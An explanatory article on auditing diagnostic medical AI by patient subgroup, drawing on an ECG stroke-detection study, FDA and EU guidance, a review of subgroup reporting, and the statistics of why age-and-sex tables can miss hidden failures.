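# Auditing medical AI by age, sex and other recorded patient attributes, and what such audits miss

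## How a medical AI is audited by patient group

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a medical image, a heart tracing or a patient's record to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers usually report its average performance on a test set, a group of patients whose data were not used to build the model. Because an average can hide a group of patients for whom the software works badly, many researchers also report results by patient group, and regulators ask for these breakdowns. The usual method is a metadata-based audit, which compares the model's performance across subgroups defined by metadata, the facts stored with each image or record, such as the patient's age and sex or the make of the scanner. Age and sex are the most common choices. A model may still fail on patients who share a feature that nobody recorded, so good results by age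 and sex may not justify confidence in it.

### From scores to metrics

A diagnostic model gives each patient a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated likelihood of disease. Doctors need a yes-or-no answer, so developers set a threshold. The software flags every patient whose score reaches the threshold and clears everyone else.

Im, Kim and Kim trained a model to tell stroke patients from other hospital inpatients by their electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. Their October 2026 study, *Hybrid Multimodal Fusion of Raw ECG Signals and Derived Measurements*, used 4,147 ECGs from 4,020 patients at one South Korean hospital. They divided the patients into five parts, or folds. In each of five rounds, they trained the model on four folds, used half of the remaining fold to set the threshold, and tested on the other half. The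 five rounds produced 2,083 test decisions.

| | Model flags stroke | Model clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 887 | 185 | 1,072 |
| No stroke | 325 | 686 | 1,011 |
| Total | 1,212 | 871 | 2,083 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the model flags, here 887 of 1,072, or 82.7%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it clears, here 686 of 1,011, or 67.9%. These comparison patients were in hospital for something else. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 1,573 (887 plus 686) of 2,083, or 75.5%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 887 of 1,212, or 73.2%.

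All four figures depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the model had a sensitivity of 80.2% and wrongly flagged 29.5% of the patients without stroke. Lowering the threshold to an average of 0.391 raised sensitivity to 90.5%, but the model then wrongly flagged 45.2% of the patients without stroke. For their main results, including the counts above, Im and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This threshold averaged 0.483 but varied widely between folds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.383 to 0.583. They advise any hospital that adopts the model to set its own threshold.

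The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The records in the stroke study form about 1.08 million pairs of one stroke record and one non-stroke record. The pooled AUROC was 0.830, so the model scored the stroke record higher in roughly 900,000 of those pairs.

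Some of these metrics depend on prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that adding more diseased cases to a test set does not in itself change sensitivity, specificity or AUROC. Precision does change. About half of the Korean records came from stroke patients, far more than a hospital would see in practice. When Im and colleagues retrained and tested the model on a subset in which 35.8% of records were strokes, precision fell from 73.5% to 61.3%, while AUROC fell only from 0.832 to 0.820. A difference in precision between two patient groups may therefore reflect how common the disease is in each.

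### The steps of an audit

An audit by patient group starts with the choice of attributes. For their stroke study, the Korean team of Im and colleagues chose sex and age. Ages have to be grouped into a few bands, since a test set rarely holds enough 71-year-olds to assess the model on them alone. Im and colleagues divided age at 65 and 75. The cutoffs matter because each metric is averaged over everyone in a band, and a band of "under 65" puts a 25-year-old together with a 64-year-old. The auditor then splits the test set into these groups and computes every metric within each one. Combining attributes, for instance to look at women over 75, gives a finer picture but smaller groups. Im and colleagues kept sex and age separate.

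Each figure also needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) recommend reporting intervals for any performance estimate and say each subset must be large enough to give a meaningful result. Im and colleagues computed each metric on each of the five test sets and reported the mean with an interval across the five, so their intervals reflect how much the results varied between folds.

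Finally, auditors compare the subgroups. They often summarise the comparison as a performance gap, the difference between the best and worst value of a metric across the subgroups of one division. The table below gives the main results of Im and colleagues. They did not report specificity by group, but it can be calculated to within a point or two from the accuracy, sensitivity and case counts they did report.

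| Group | Records per fold | Stroke share | AUROC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 183 | 48% | 0.826 (0.794–0.859) | 81.4% | 68% |
| Men | 233 | 55% | 0.837 (0.806–0.867) | 83.7% | 67% |
| Under 65 | 183 | 40% | 0.834 (0.807–0.860) | 74.5% | 78% |
| 65–74 | 97 | 61% | 0.797 (0.725–0.869) | 86.3% | 55% |
| 75 and over | 137 | 61% | 0.812 (0.729–0.896) | 86.9% | 57% |

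The AUROC gap is 0.011 between the sexes and 0.037 between the age bands. The intervals overlap in both comparisons, and the paper concludes that the model worked "without a clear performance gap" by sex or age. But it adds that firm conclusions about differences in discrimination between the age groups are difficult, with an average of only 97 records per fold in the middle band and 137 in the oldest. An interval from 0.729 to 0.896 is compatible with the model doing either much better or much worse on the oldest patients than on the young.

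In the threshold-based columns, by contrast, sensitivity rises by about 12 percentage points from the youngest age band to the oldest. The authors declined to interpret this as evidence that the model identifies stroke better in older patients. The derived specificities support their caution, because among patients without stroke, the model wrongly flagged about 22% of those under 65 and between 43% and 45% of those above. That comparison uses several hundred records of patients without stroke, and the difference is several times larger than sampling error would produce.

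The AUROC within an age band could not have revealed this, because it compares older stroke patients only with other older patients. If the model added 0.1 to the score of everyone over 65, the ranking within that group would not change, but more of its members, with and without strokes, would cross the common threshold. Something like this seems to have happened. The paper reports that the model gave higher scores to older patients, although age was not an input, and the patients it wrongly flagged had a mean age of 67.2, against 56.8 for those it correctly cleared. The paper attributes the rise in sensitivity partly to the larger share of strokes among older patients, but a larger share would not by itself raise sensitivity. The shift in scores is the likelier cause. So even for an attribute that the auditors examined, the verdict depends on the metric, because the model has no clear age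 gap in ranking but a large one in false alarms.

The data also prevented Im and colleagues from assessing the influence of ethnicity, other illnesses or social circumstances. They could not separate strokes caused by a blocked vessel from those caused by a bleed, because the data did not record the subtype. Their comparison group consisted of general inpatients, so the study does not show how the model would perform on people with seizures, fainting or other conditions that resemble stroke.

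### Why age and sex are the default

Auditors prefer age and sex largely because these data are available. Hospitals store scans in a common file format, DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), in which every image has a header with descriptive fields. The patient table in DICOM (2025) classes birth date and sex as Type 2, which means the fields must be present but, under DICOM (2026), can be empty if the value is unknown. Ethnic group is Type 3, or optional, and the absence of an optional field has no significance under DICOM (2024). The patient table has no field for income or skin tone. Weight, smoking status, occupation and age are optional fields in a separate table of DICOM (2026), but age can also be calculated from the birth date and the date of the scan.

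Research datasets also record age and sex more often than race or ethnicity. All five public datasets used in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* recorded sex and age, but only two recorded race. Among 192 datasets behind commercial eye-imaging AI, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found age in 52%, sex in 51% and ethnicity in 21%. Skin tone is recorded even less often, even in dermatology, where it affects the image. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, found skin type in 3 of 54 public datasets. One of those three had only one image of the darkest of the six types on the standard scale, which made it impossible to audit that group.

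Even when a dataset records sensitive attributes, the missing values may follow a pattern. In MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection of chest X-rays, race and insurance type are missing for about 100,000 images. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, the hospital collected this information only from patients who went on to intensive care. An audit by race on that collection therefore covers the sicker patients and leaves out those who came only to the emergency department.

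Fields that describe the image itself are often no better. Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, processed the headers of 151,090 imaging studies from a German university hospital. The body part was missing in 32% of image series, and 95% had no valid entry for left or right. Some of those gaps are harmless, since a head scan has no side, but 88% of hand series also lacked a valid entry. Camilleri, Gouzou and colleagues (2026), in *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data*, found that the body-part field in Scottish brain scans was empty for 54% of MRI series and 41% of CT series. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the text field describing each series gave the projection (the direction from which the X-ray was taken) for only 56.5% of 22,274 images, and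 in 2.9% of those it would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one.

Age and sex are not always recorded either. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* found that 22 of 62 public datasets cited in recent conference papers did not report patients' ages. *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive* found that fewer than half of the studies in that archive, the largest public repository of cancer images, gave any demographic information. Some information missing from the header can be found in other records. Camilleri and colleagues obtained birth year, sex and a deprivation index by linking the Scottish scans to national health records, which makes an audit by social disadvantage feasible for anyone with the necessary permissions. However, the approval for the Scottish project listed individual header fields, and researchers received only those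 fields.

### Hidden stratification and shortcuts

Hidden stratification occurs when the data contain unlabelled subsets on which a model performs differently. Homeyer and colleagues report performance differences of more than 20% in some cases and say they are most likely in subsets that are rare, poorly labelled or distinguished by subtle signs.

The two kinds of stroke in the Korean data may be such subsets, but no one can check without the subtype. The study's error analysis contains a milder case. In some records, the ECG machine had failed to measure the P wave, the small deflection before each heartbeat's main spike. The counts imply that the model caught about 90% of the strokes in those records and about 81% in the rest. Failed measurements become more common with age, so the age effect may account for part of this difference. The rows for men and women don't show the difference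 at all.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the disease, such as a treatment device visible in the image. A model that relies on a shortcut performs well only on data where the feature predicts the label.

Before settling on their model's inputs, Im and colleagues found that one measurement of the heart's electrical recovery time was missing in 4.5% of the stroke records and in none of the others. This happened because the hospital's stroke ECGs dated from 2011 to 2021 and the comparison ECGs only from 2015 to 2019. The year of recording predicted almost perfectly (AUROC 0.976) whether the value was missing. A model told which values were missing could have learned to treat this gap as a sign of stroke. The team removed that signal, then retrained the model on the years common to both groups, testing it each time on a year it had not seen.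 The AUROC of 0.820 comes from these tests. They kept similar signals for missing P-wave measurements and acknowledge that they could not tell whether these reflect stroke or the conditions of recording.

A table by age and sex would probably not have exposed the problem with the calendar. The missing value would have raised stroke patients' scores in every row, making each row's results look better. The team found the problem by examining the year of recording, which was already in the metadata.

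## Surveys of what regulators ask for and what studies report

In the United States, a company that wants to sell diagnostic AI generally has to send evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medical devices. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance issued on January 7, 2025, sets out what that evidence should contain, including results by patient group. In such guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required, and a company can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

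### What the FDA recommends

The agency recommends that companies write a plan for subgroup analysis before they run the test. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, the site that supplied the data and the equipment used to collect them, such as the brand of camera. Where relevant, it should also cover user skill, device settings and any other factor that could distort the results. In its advice on test data, the agency lists severity, subtype and other illnesses as examples of disease variables. It also mentions height, weight, imaging protocols and recording conditions, such as whether the patient was walking about or in intensive care.

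The Korean stroke study has a breakdown by sex and age at a single hospital, so it would cover only part of this list. The FDA suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate for testing a device.

The reason for going beyond demographics is the risk of shortcuts. The agency's examples are a dataset in which every diseased patient was examined on the same machine, and photographs of melanoma that include a ruler. If the test data contain the same pattern, the shortcut will be hard to detect, which is one reason to use test data from sites not involved in development. A table of results by site might reveal reliance on the ruler if only some clinics include one when they photograph moles.

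Someone still has to name each group in advance. The FDA wants companies to set their analysis plans before seeing the results, because analyses devised afterward may bias the assessment. This is sensible, since anyone who divides the data in enough ways will find a group that appears to do badly by chance. But a plan can include rulers only if someone has noticed them. The draft allows for "other relevant confounding factors", which could include an unusual feature, but it doesn't help anyone discover one.

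One FDA recommendation covers a group that patient records don't define, the cases whose images a device rejects. Some devices filter out poor-quality images before the model analyses them. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model but filter images more or less strictly. The stricter app would probably appear more accurate, because some of the images it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases. The agency advises companies to check what share of cases the filter rejects and to recalculate the results, counting every rejected case as an error. An app that rejected 10% of images and was right on 90% of the rest would then score 81%.

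The draft is looser about group size. A company needs enough patients for a statistically powered result only if it makes a specific claim about a subgroup. Otherwise it should try to include "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup", which the agency does not define. A company could follow this advice and still produce intervals as wide as the one for the oldest patients in the stroke study.

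Companies without demographic information can explain why it is missing, why the evidence is good enough without it, and how they have controlled the resulting risk. This exception could apply to a large share of submissions, since so many datasets lack race or ethnicity. The agency is stricter about known weaknesses. If a device poses a significant risk to some of its intended patients, telling users about it may not be enough.

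The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the draft on the B-list, for documents that the agency would publish if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on October 2 that finalising the draft is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. No final version had appeared by early December 2026.

### Generative AI devices

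On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as written advice. The agency is considering benchmark tests for these devices in ten areas, including subgroup performance. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the groups to compare include demographic groups and people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy. Hospitals rarely record a patient's accent, but benchmark tests can use prepared cases, so a developer could vary the accent or wording in those cases instead of relying on patient records.

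Many of these devices will run on a general-purpose model from another company, so the FDA also raises the possibility of a voluntary, confidential file in which that company would describe its model, including benchmark results by subgroup. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions, but doctors and patients would not see it.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, notes that the FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could affect small groups in particular. Monitoring may eventually gather more patients from a rare group than any test set holds, but those patients would be using the device before anyone knew how well it worked for them.

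The FDA describes *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a basis for discussion, not as draft or final guidance. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

### Reporting standards and European rules

Researchers who publish studies of medical AI have separate standards to follow. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It covers performance estimates with confidence intervals, including estimates for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is an international consensus guideline that covers the whole life of a medical AI tool. Under its fairness recommendations, developers should identify possible sources of bias early, collect the relevant attributes of patients and data, and then evaluate the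 tool for bias. Both are voluntary unless a journal or funder requires them.

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers must specify which patients the device is intended for, but the regulation contains no general list of subgroups to test. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) point out in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* that a CE mark, like FDA approval, indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups.

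The EU's AI Act goes further. As passed in 2024, it treats AI in medical devices as high-risk when the device needs an assessment by an outside body. Providers of high-risk systems must use data that sufficiently represent the people the system is meant for, and must examine the data for possible biases. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used, which could require providers to account for differences between hospitals as well as between patients. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must state how well the system performs for specific groups of people. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

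### What published studies report

Walston and colleagues examined how often published studies of commercial radiology AI report results by patient group. They searched PubMed and the Health AI Register, an independent list of CE-marked AI products, on November 29, 2024. They kept peer-reviewed studies from 2010 onwards that had tested a commercially available product on patients from outside its development data. This left 545 studies of 252 products from 142 manufacturers.

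The team checked whether each study gave the number of patients in at least two groups defined by sex, age, or race or ethnicity. An average age would not count, because it does not divide the patients into groups. The team also looked for a performance figure, such as sensitivity, for at least two such groups.

| Attribute | Studies where it applies | Gave patient numbers by group | Gave performance by group | Gave both |
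|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 545 | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 545 | 392 | 83 | 77 |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate, where a comparison between men and women does not apply. Of the 366 studies that recorded how many men and women they tested, 59 (16%) also reported how well the product worked for each sex. The other 307 also had the information needed for this comparison, so missing metadata cannot explain why they did not publish one.

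More studies gave results by age than by sex, but 27 of the 67 did not state how many patients were in each age group. A reader of those studies cannot tell whether a low figure for the over-75s comes from 500 patients or from 12. Studies rarely reported race or ethnicity in any form. Only 45 gave patient numbers by race or ethnicity, and 12 of those reported that most of their patients belonged to a single group.

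Reporting also varied with the type of scan. Of 79 chest X-ray studies, 24 (30%) reported results for at least one kind of group, compared with 21 of 215 CT studies (10%) and 7 of 90 MRI studies (8%). None of the 16 prostate studies did.

The 77 studies with both numbers and results cover 52 products. A hospital considering buying any of the other 200 would find no study in this collection that gave both. The published evidence is also concentrated on a few products. Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray reader, was the most studied, with 34 studies. Of these, 16 gave results for some group, about a fifth of all the studies with such results. By contrast, 135 products had only one validation study of any kind.

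Walston and colleagues then tested whether later studies were more likely to report results by group. The odds of such reporting rose by about 4% with each later year of publication (odds ratio 1.039, 95% confidence interval 0.959 to 1.127). Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no change, the rise is not statistically significant. The team concludes that this kind of reporting has not become more common.

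That conclusion is a little too strong, because the data are compatible with a real improvement as well as with none. Over ten years, the odds would fall by about a third at the lower end of the interval and more than triple at the upper end. The odds that authors described their patients did rise, by about 6.5% a year, a statistically significant change. The search ended in November 2024, six weeks before the FDA issued its draft, so the review cannot show whether the draft has had any effect.

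The review found no link between company money and reporting results by group, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Among the 458 studies that described their funding, 78 were sponsored by the product's manufacturer. Sponsored and unsponsored studies had almost the same odds of reporting results by group (odds ratio 1.010), but the interval ran from 0.492 to 1.92, so sponsored studies could have had half the odds of the others or nearly twice the odds. The result was similarly unclear for ties between authors and manufacturers, which were present in 269 studies (odds ratio 0.736, interval 0.437 to 1.23).

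The review establishes a lack of published evidence, but these products may still have been tested by group. Regulators do not require companies to publish the evidence they submit, so a company may have results by age and sex that appear in no journal. Researchers may also run the comparison, see nothing of interest and leave it out of the paper. The 77 studies are therefore a minimum for the amount of testing done.

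The review also does not show that the products are biased, because Walston and colleagues did not measure performance differences between groups. A product with no published breakdown may work equally well for everyone. The researchers did calculate how badly a product could perform for one group without the average revealing it, and how many patients a fair comparison would need, but these calculations do not show that any product fails in this way.

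A more important limit for the question of hidden failures is that the review counted only results by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. A study that reported results only by scanner, hospital or disease severity would count as having no subgroup results. Walston and colleagues mention that many validation studies compare results by scanner manufacturer and clinical setting, but they did not count these comparisons. So the review cannot show how often researchers cover the rest of the FDA's list, which is the part most likely to expose a shortcut linked to equipment. A single author also designed and carried out the work, which the team acknowledges may have affected the selection of studies.

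Some of the team's recommendations would take little effort. They want researchers to describe their patients even when nobody expects age, sex or race to matter, because a model may pick up differences that a doctor would not think relevant. Where a hospital has not recorded these attributes, they suggest a second test on a benchmark dataset that includes them. A performance gap between groups in that dataset could point to a weakness in the product's training data, but it would not show how the product performs at the hospital, whose patients and scanners may be different.

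### What the FDA's own records contain

An older survey, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, covered the public documents for 692 AI devices that the FDA approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their age. These figures cover only whether a document described the patients, which requires much less than giving results for each group. The public documents are also far shorter than the files that companies submit, so they may omit even more of what companies tested than journal articles do.

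The number of devices has nearly doubled since then. Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 with FDA clearance or approval by December 5, 2025, and searched for registered clinical trials and publications on them. Only 34 devices, or 2.5%, were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them over time instead of using old records. Three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Lunde describes the studies' subgroup analyses as limited and notes that they often excluded vulnerable patients.

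Lunde also found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices, which seems inconsistent with the 545 studies in the Osaka review. Most likely, Lunde counted publications from the registered trials, while Walston and colleagues accepted any external test of a product's accuracy and included products sold only in Europe. Because there are so few registered trials, published evidence on how these devices work for different patients has to come mainly from accuracy studies like those Walston and colleagues reviewed.

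## What the arithmetic allows a subgroup table to show

Most of the studies in the Osaka review give only an overall figure for a product, not results by patient group. An overall figure still limits how badly the product can do for any one group, and the limit is easy to calculate. Results by group narrow the possibilities further, but how much depends on the number of diseased patients in each group and on whether the groups correspond to the cause of a failure.

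### The worst case behind an average

Walston and colleagues used the chest X-ray reader Lunit Insight CXR as their example. They collected 64 sensitivity figures from 27 studies of it, and these averaged 84%. Women made up an average of 47% of the patients.

Imagine 1,000 diseased patients, 470 of them women. With a sensitivity of 84%, the software misses 160 people. The worst case for women is that all 160 are women, which would mean that it caught only 310 of the 470, or 66%. The general formula is

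S_min = 1 − (1 − S_overall) / x

where S_overall is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the diseased patients. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. This happens easily with small groups. Asian patients typically made up 14% of the datasets that recorded race or ethnicity, or 140 people in every 1,000. The software misses 160, so it could miss every one of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%.

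The formula also works for specificity, with x as the group's share of the healthy patients, and for accuracy, with x as the group's share of all patients. It does not work for AUROC, because the overall AUROC also compares diseased patients in one group with healthy patients in another.

Walston and colleagues used each group's share of all patients as a stand-in for its share of patients with the disease, but the two can differ. If women made up 47% of all patients but only 35% of those with the disease, the minimum for women would be 54% instead of 66%.

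The worst case assumes that the software never misses anyone outside the group, which is unrealistic. If it caught 90% of the patients outside each group, its sensitivity would be about 77% for the women and 47% for the Asian patients. An average of 84% is therefore fairly reassuring about a group that makes up half the patients, but a reader can infer very little from it about a group that makes up a seventh.

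Each row of a table split by sex is also an average, so the problem remains. In the Korean stroke study, the model missed 18.6% of the strokes in women. If up to 18.6% of the women who had strokes shared some unrecorded feature, the model could have missed all of their strokes and every number in the table would be the same.

### What a hidden failure looks like in a split by sex

A breakdown by sex can reveal a failure tied to an unrecorded feature if the feature is more common in one sex than in the other. Suppose that a model's sensitivity depends on one feature of the image and on nothing else. The feature could be a chest drain, a tube that treats a collapsed lung and for which researchers have real figures by sex. Call the sensitivity a when the feature is present and b when it is absent. If a share p of one sex's diseased images have the feature, the sensitivity for that sex is pa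 + (1 − p)b. Subtracting the women's figure from the men's gives

sex gap = (p_men − p_women) × (a − b)

The gap between the sexes equals the hidden gap multiplied by the difference between the sexes in how common the feature is. The following numbers are invented.

| | Diseased images with the feature | Sensitivity with it | Sensitivity without it | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.750 |
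| Women | 43% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.729 |

The model misses 10% of the cases with the feature and 40% of those without it, a difference of 30 percentage points. In the table by sex, the difference is only 2.1 points, which most auditors would accept. If the feature were equally common in both sexes, the table would show no gap, even if the model missed every case without the feature. For the gap to reach 10 points, the feature would have to be 33 points more common in one sex than in the other.

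Demographers have long used a more general version of this calculation, which the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. It splits the difference between two rates, such as the death rates of two populations, into two parts. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, the first part comes from differences in the make-up of the two populations, and the second from different rates among people of the same kind. In the invented example, the model does equally well for men and women whose images are alike, so the second part is zero and all 2.1 points come from the make-up of the two groups.

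In real data both parts are usually present, and they can cancel out. If the model caught 64% of the women's cases without the feature, instead of 60%, women would score 0.752 and men 0.750. A table by sex would then show almost no difference, even though the model still did far worse in both sexes on images without the feature.

A gap that does appear can also mislead. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups contain different mixes of patients. They suggest supplementing the usual table with comparisons that adjust for such differences, for instance by giving some patients more weight. In the invented example, an auditor could weight the women's images so that half of them had the feature.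 The sex gap would then disappear, correctly showing that sex was not the cause. But the auditor can make this adjustment only if someone has recorded the feature, and in that case simply comparing images with and without it would reveal the whole 30 points.

### How many patients a comparison needs

Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity, so a test set with thousands of people may still give an imprecise figure. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold for classification*, give the standard error of a sensitivity S as the square root of S(1 − S)/n, where n is the number of diseased patients. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. They generally suggest an interval no more than 10 points wide, or 5 points on either side. For a sensitivity of 90%, this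 requires

n = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.05)² = 138.3

or 139 diseased patients, after rounding up. Dividing by the prevalence gives the total number of patients.

Walston and colleagues arrived at the same 139 for software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. They chose tuberculosis because the World Health Organization recommends a sensitivity near 90% and the studies usually report prevalence. An audit by sex needs 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. They calculated that this requires 1,399 patients of each sex, or 2,798 in all, in a population where 10% have the disease. The study they used as their example had 553 men and 679 women. At that prevalence, about 55 of the men would have had tuberculosis, so a sensitivity of 90% for men would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

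They then applied the calculation to 21 tuberculosis datasets from 16 studies and judged that 14 were probably too small for an analysis by sex. Prevalence mattered as much as size. One dataset had 5,887 patients, but only 0.3% had tuberculosis, so it would have needed more than 50,000 patients of each sex. Another had only 774 patients, but a third had tuberculosis, so it needed only 420 of each sex. It fell just short, with 396 men and 378 women.

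Even 139 diseased patients of each sex may be too few to detect a gap between the sexes, though they are enough to make each sex's figure reasonably precise. A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With 139 diseased patients of each sex, a standard test reaches 80% power only if the gap is at least about 12 points, such as 90% for men and 78% for women. Detecting a gap between 90% and 85% with the same power would take about 680 diseased patients of each sex. At a prevalence of 10%, a study would need about 6,800 men and 6,800 women to include that many, and only the largest of the tuberculosis studies had enough.

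The same calculation shows that a table by sex is an inefficient way to find a hidden failure. In the invented example, the sexes differ by 2.1 points, and an auditor would need about 6,850 diseased patients of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If someone had recorded the feature, about 30 diseased patients with it and 30 without it would be enough to detect the 30-point gap. An afternoon of labelling could therefore help more than thousands of extra patients, if the auditor knew which feature to label.

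### What a non-significant difference means

An audit that finds no statistically significant difference between two groups has not shown that the model works equally well for both, though auditors often conclude that it has. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups truly perform alike. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a low p-value is evidence against equality but that no p-value, however high, is evidence for it. A small study will usually produce a high p-value whether or not the groups differ.

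In *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, El Othmani and Naouali (2026) study software that estimates pain from faces and bodily signals. They report consistent performance across demographic groups, with "no significant disparities". But their smallest groups contained between 16 and 36 cases, and they calculated that the power for these groups was 58% to 65%. They would therefore have missed a real disparity of the size they assumed 35% to 42% of the time, and a smaller one more often. They state in the abstract that several comparisons were underpowered, and say in the paper that failing to detect a disparity in these groups is not evidence that none exists.

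A better method is equivalence testing, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. The researcher first decides how large a difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points of sensitivity in either direction. The groups count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that range. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

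This standard is hard for an audit to meet. Suppose a tuberculosis study had 139 diseased patients of each sex and the software detected exactly 90% of cases in each group. The 90% interval for the difference would run from about −5.9 to +5.9 points, so the study would fail to establish equality within 5 points even though the two results were identical. It would need about 195 diseased patients of each sex to pass, and more if the results differed at all. The choice of 5 points also cannot be settled statistically, because it is a judgement about how many extra missed cases are acceptable in one group.

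Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, list three possible explanations for a clean audit, all of which look the same in the printed results: the model has no gap, the auditors looked at the wrong features, or a group was too small for the test to detect anything. They ran an auditing procedure on synthetic patients whose true disparities they knew. Across 15 attributes, such as income and insurance, the number of significant results had a correlation of only 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap that the data could have detected, so significance depended heavily on the amount of data as well as on how unequal the model was.

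They also tested a tool meant to explain where a disparity comes from. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they gave it the wrong columns of data, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was the source, and gave no sign that anything was wrong. These results show that more patients would not help an auditor who is examining the wrong feature, but because the data were artificial, they don't show how often real audits fail this way.

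### Combinations of attributes

A model's performance can also differ widely between combinations of recorded attributes, even when it looks equal across the groups for each attribute alone. In this invented table, each of the four combinations of sex and age contains the same number of diseased patients.

| Sensitivity | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 60% | 75% |
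| Women | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Both sexes | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In an audit by sex, the model detects 75% of cases in both men and women. An audit by age also shows no difference. Yet the model misses 40% of cases among older men and younger women. A hidden feature that is equally common in both sexes would escape an audit by sex through the same arithmetic, but here the auditor already has the age and sex data needed to find the problem.

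Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this pattern after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a model selects only black men and white women, so it selects half of each sex and half of each race but no black women. They found less extreme versions when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. A 2019 follow-up study found that common methods for making models fairer often equalised results on single attributes but left substantial gaps on combinations of them, according to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The original paper's main dataset was about crime in American communities, so it is unclear how often diagnostic models behave this way.

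An audit can test combinations of attributes, but the groups quickly become too small. *Demographic subgroup-aware analysis of blood pressure predictive models* (Kolawole, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested software that estimates blood pressure from a light sensor on the skin, using data from 2,315 intensive-care patients. The smallest age band, 18 to 25, had 40 patients, and the smallest ethnic group, Asian, had 75. If age and ethnicity were unrelated, only one or two patients would belong to both groups, even before a split by sex. Crossing age, race and sex produced 56 groups, with an average of 41 patients each. The team kept a fifth of the data for the final test, equivalent to about eight patients per group. Each patient contributed many ten-second recordings, but recordings from the same person tend to resemble one another, so counting recordings makes the groups look larger than they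 are.

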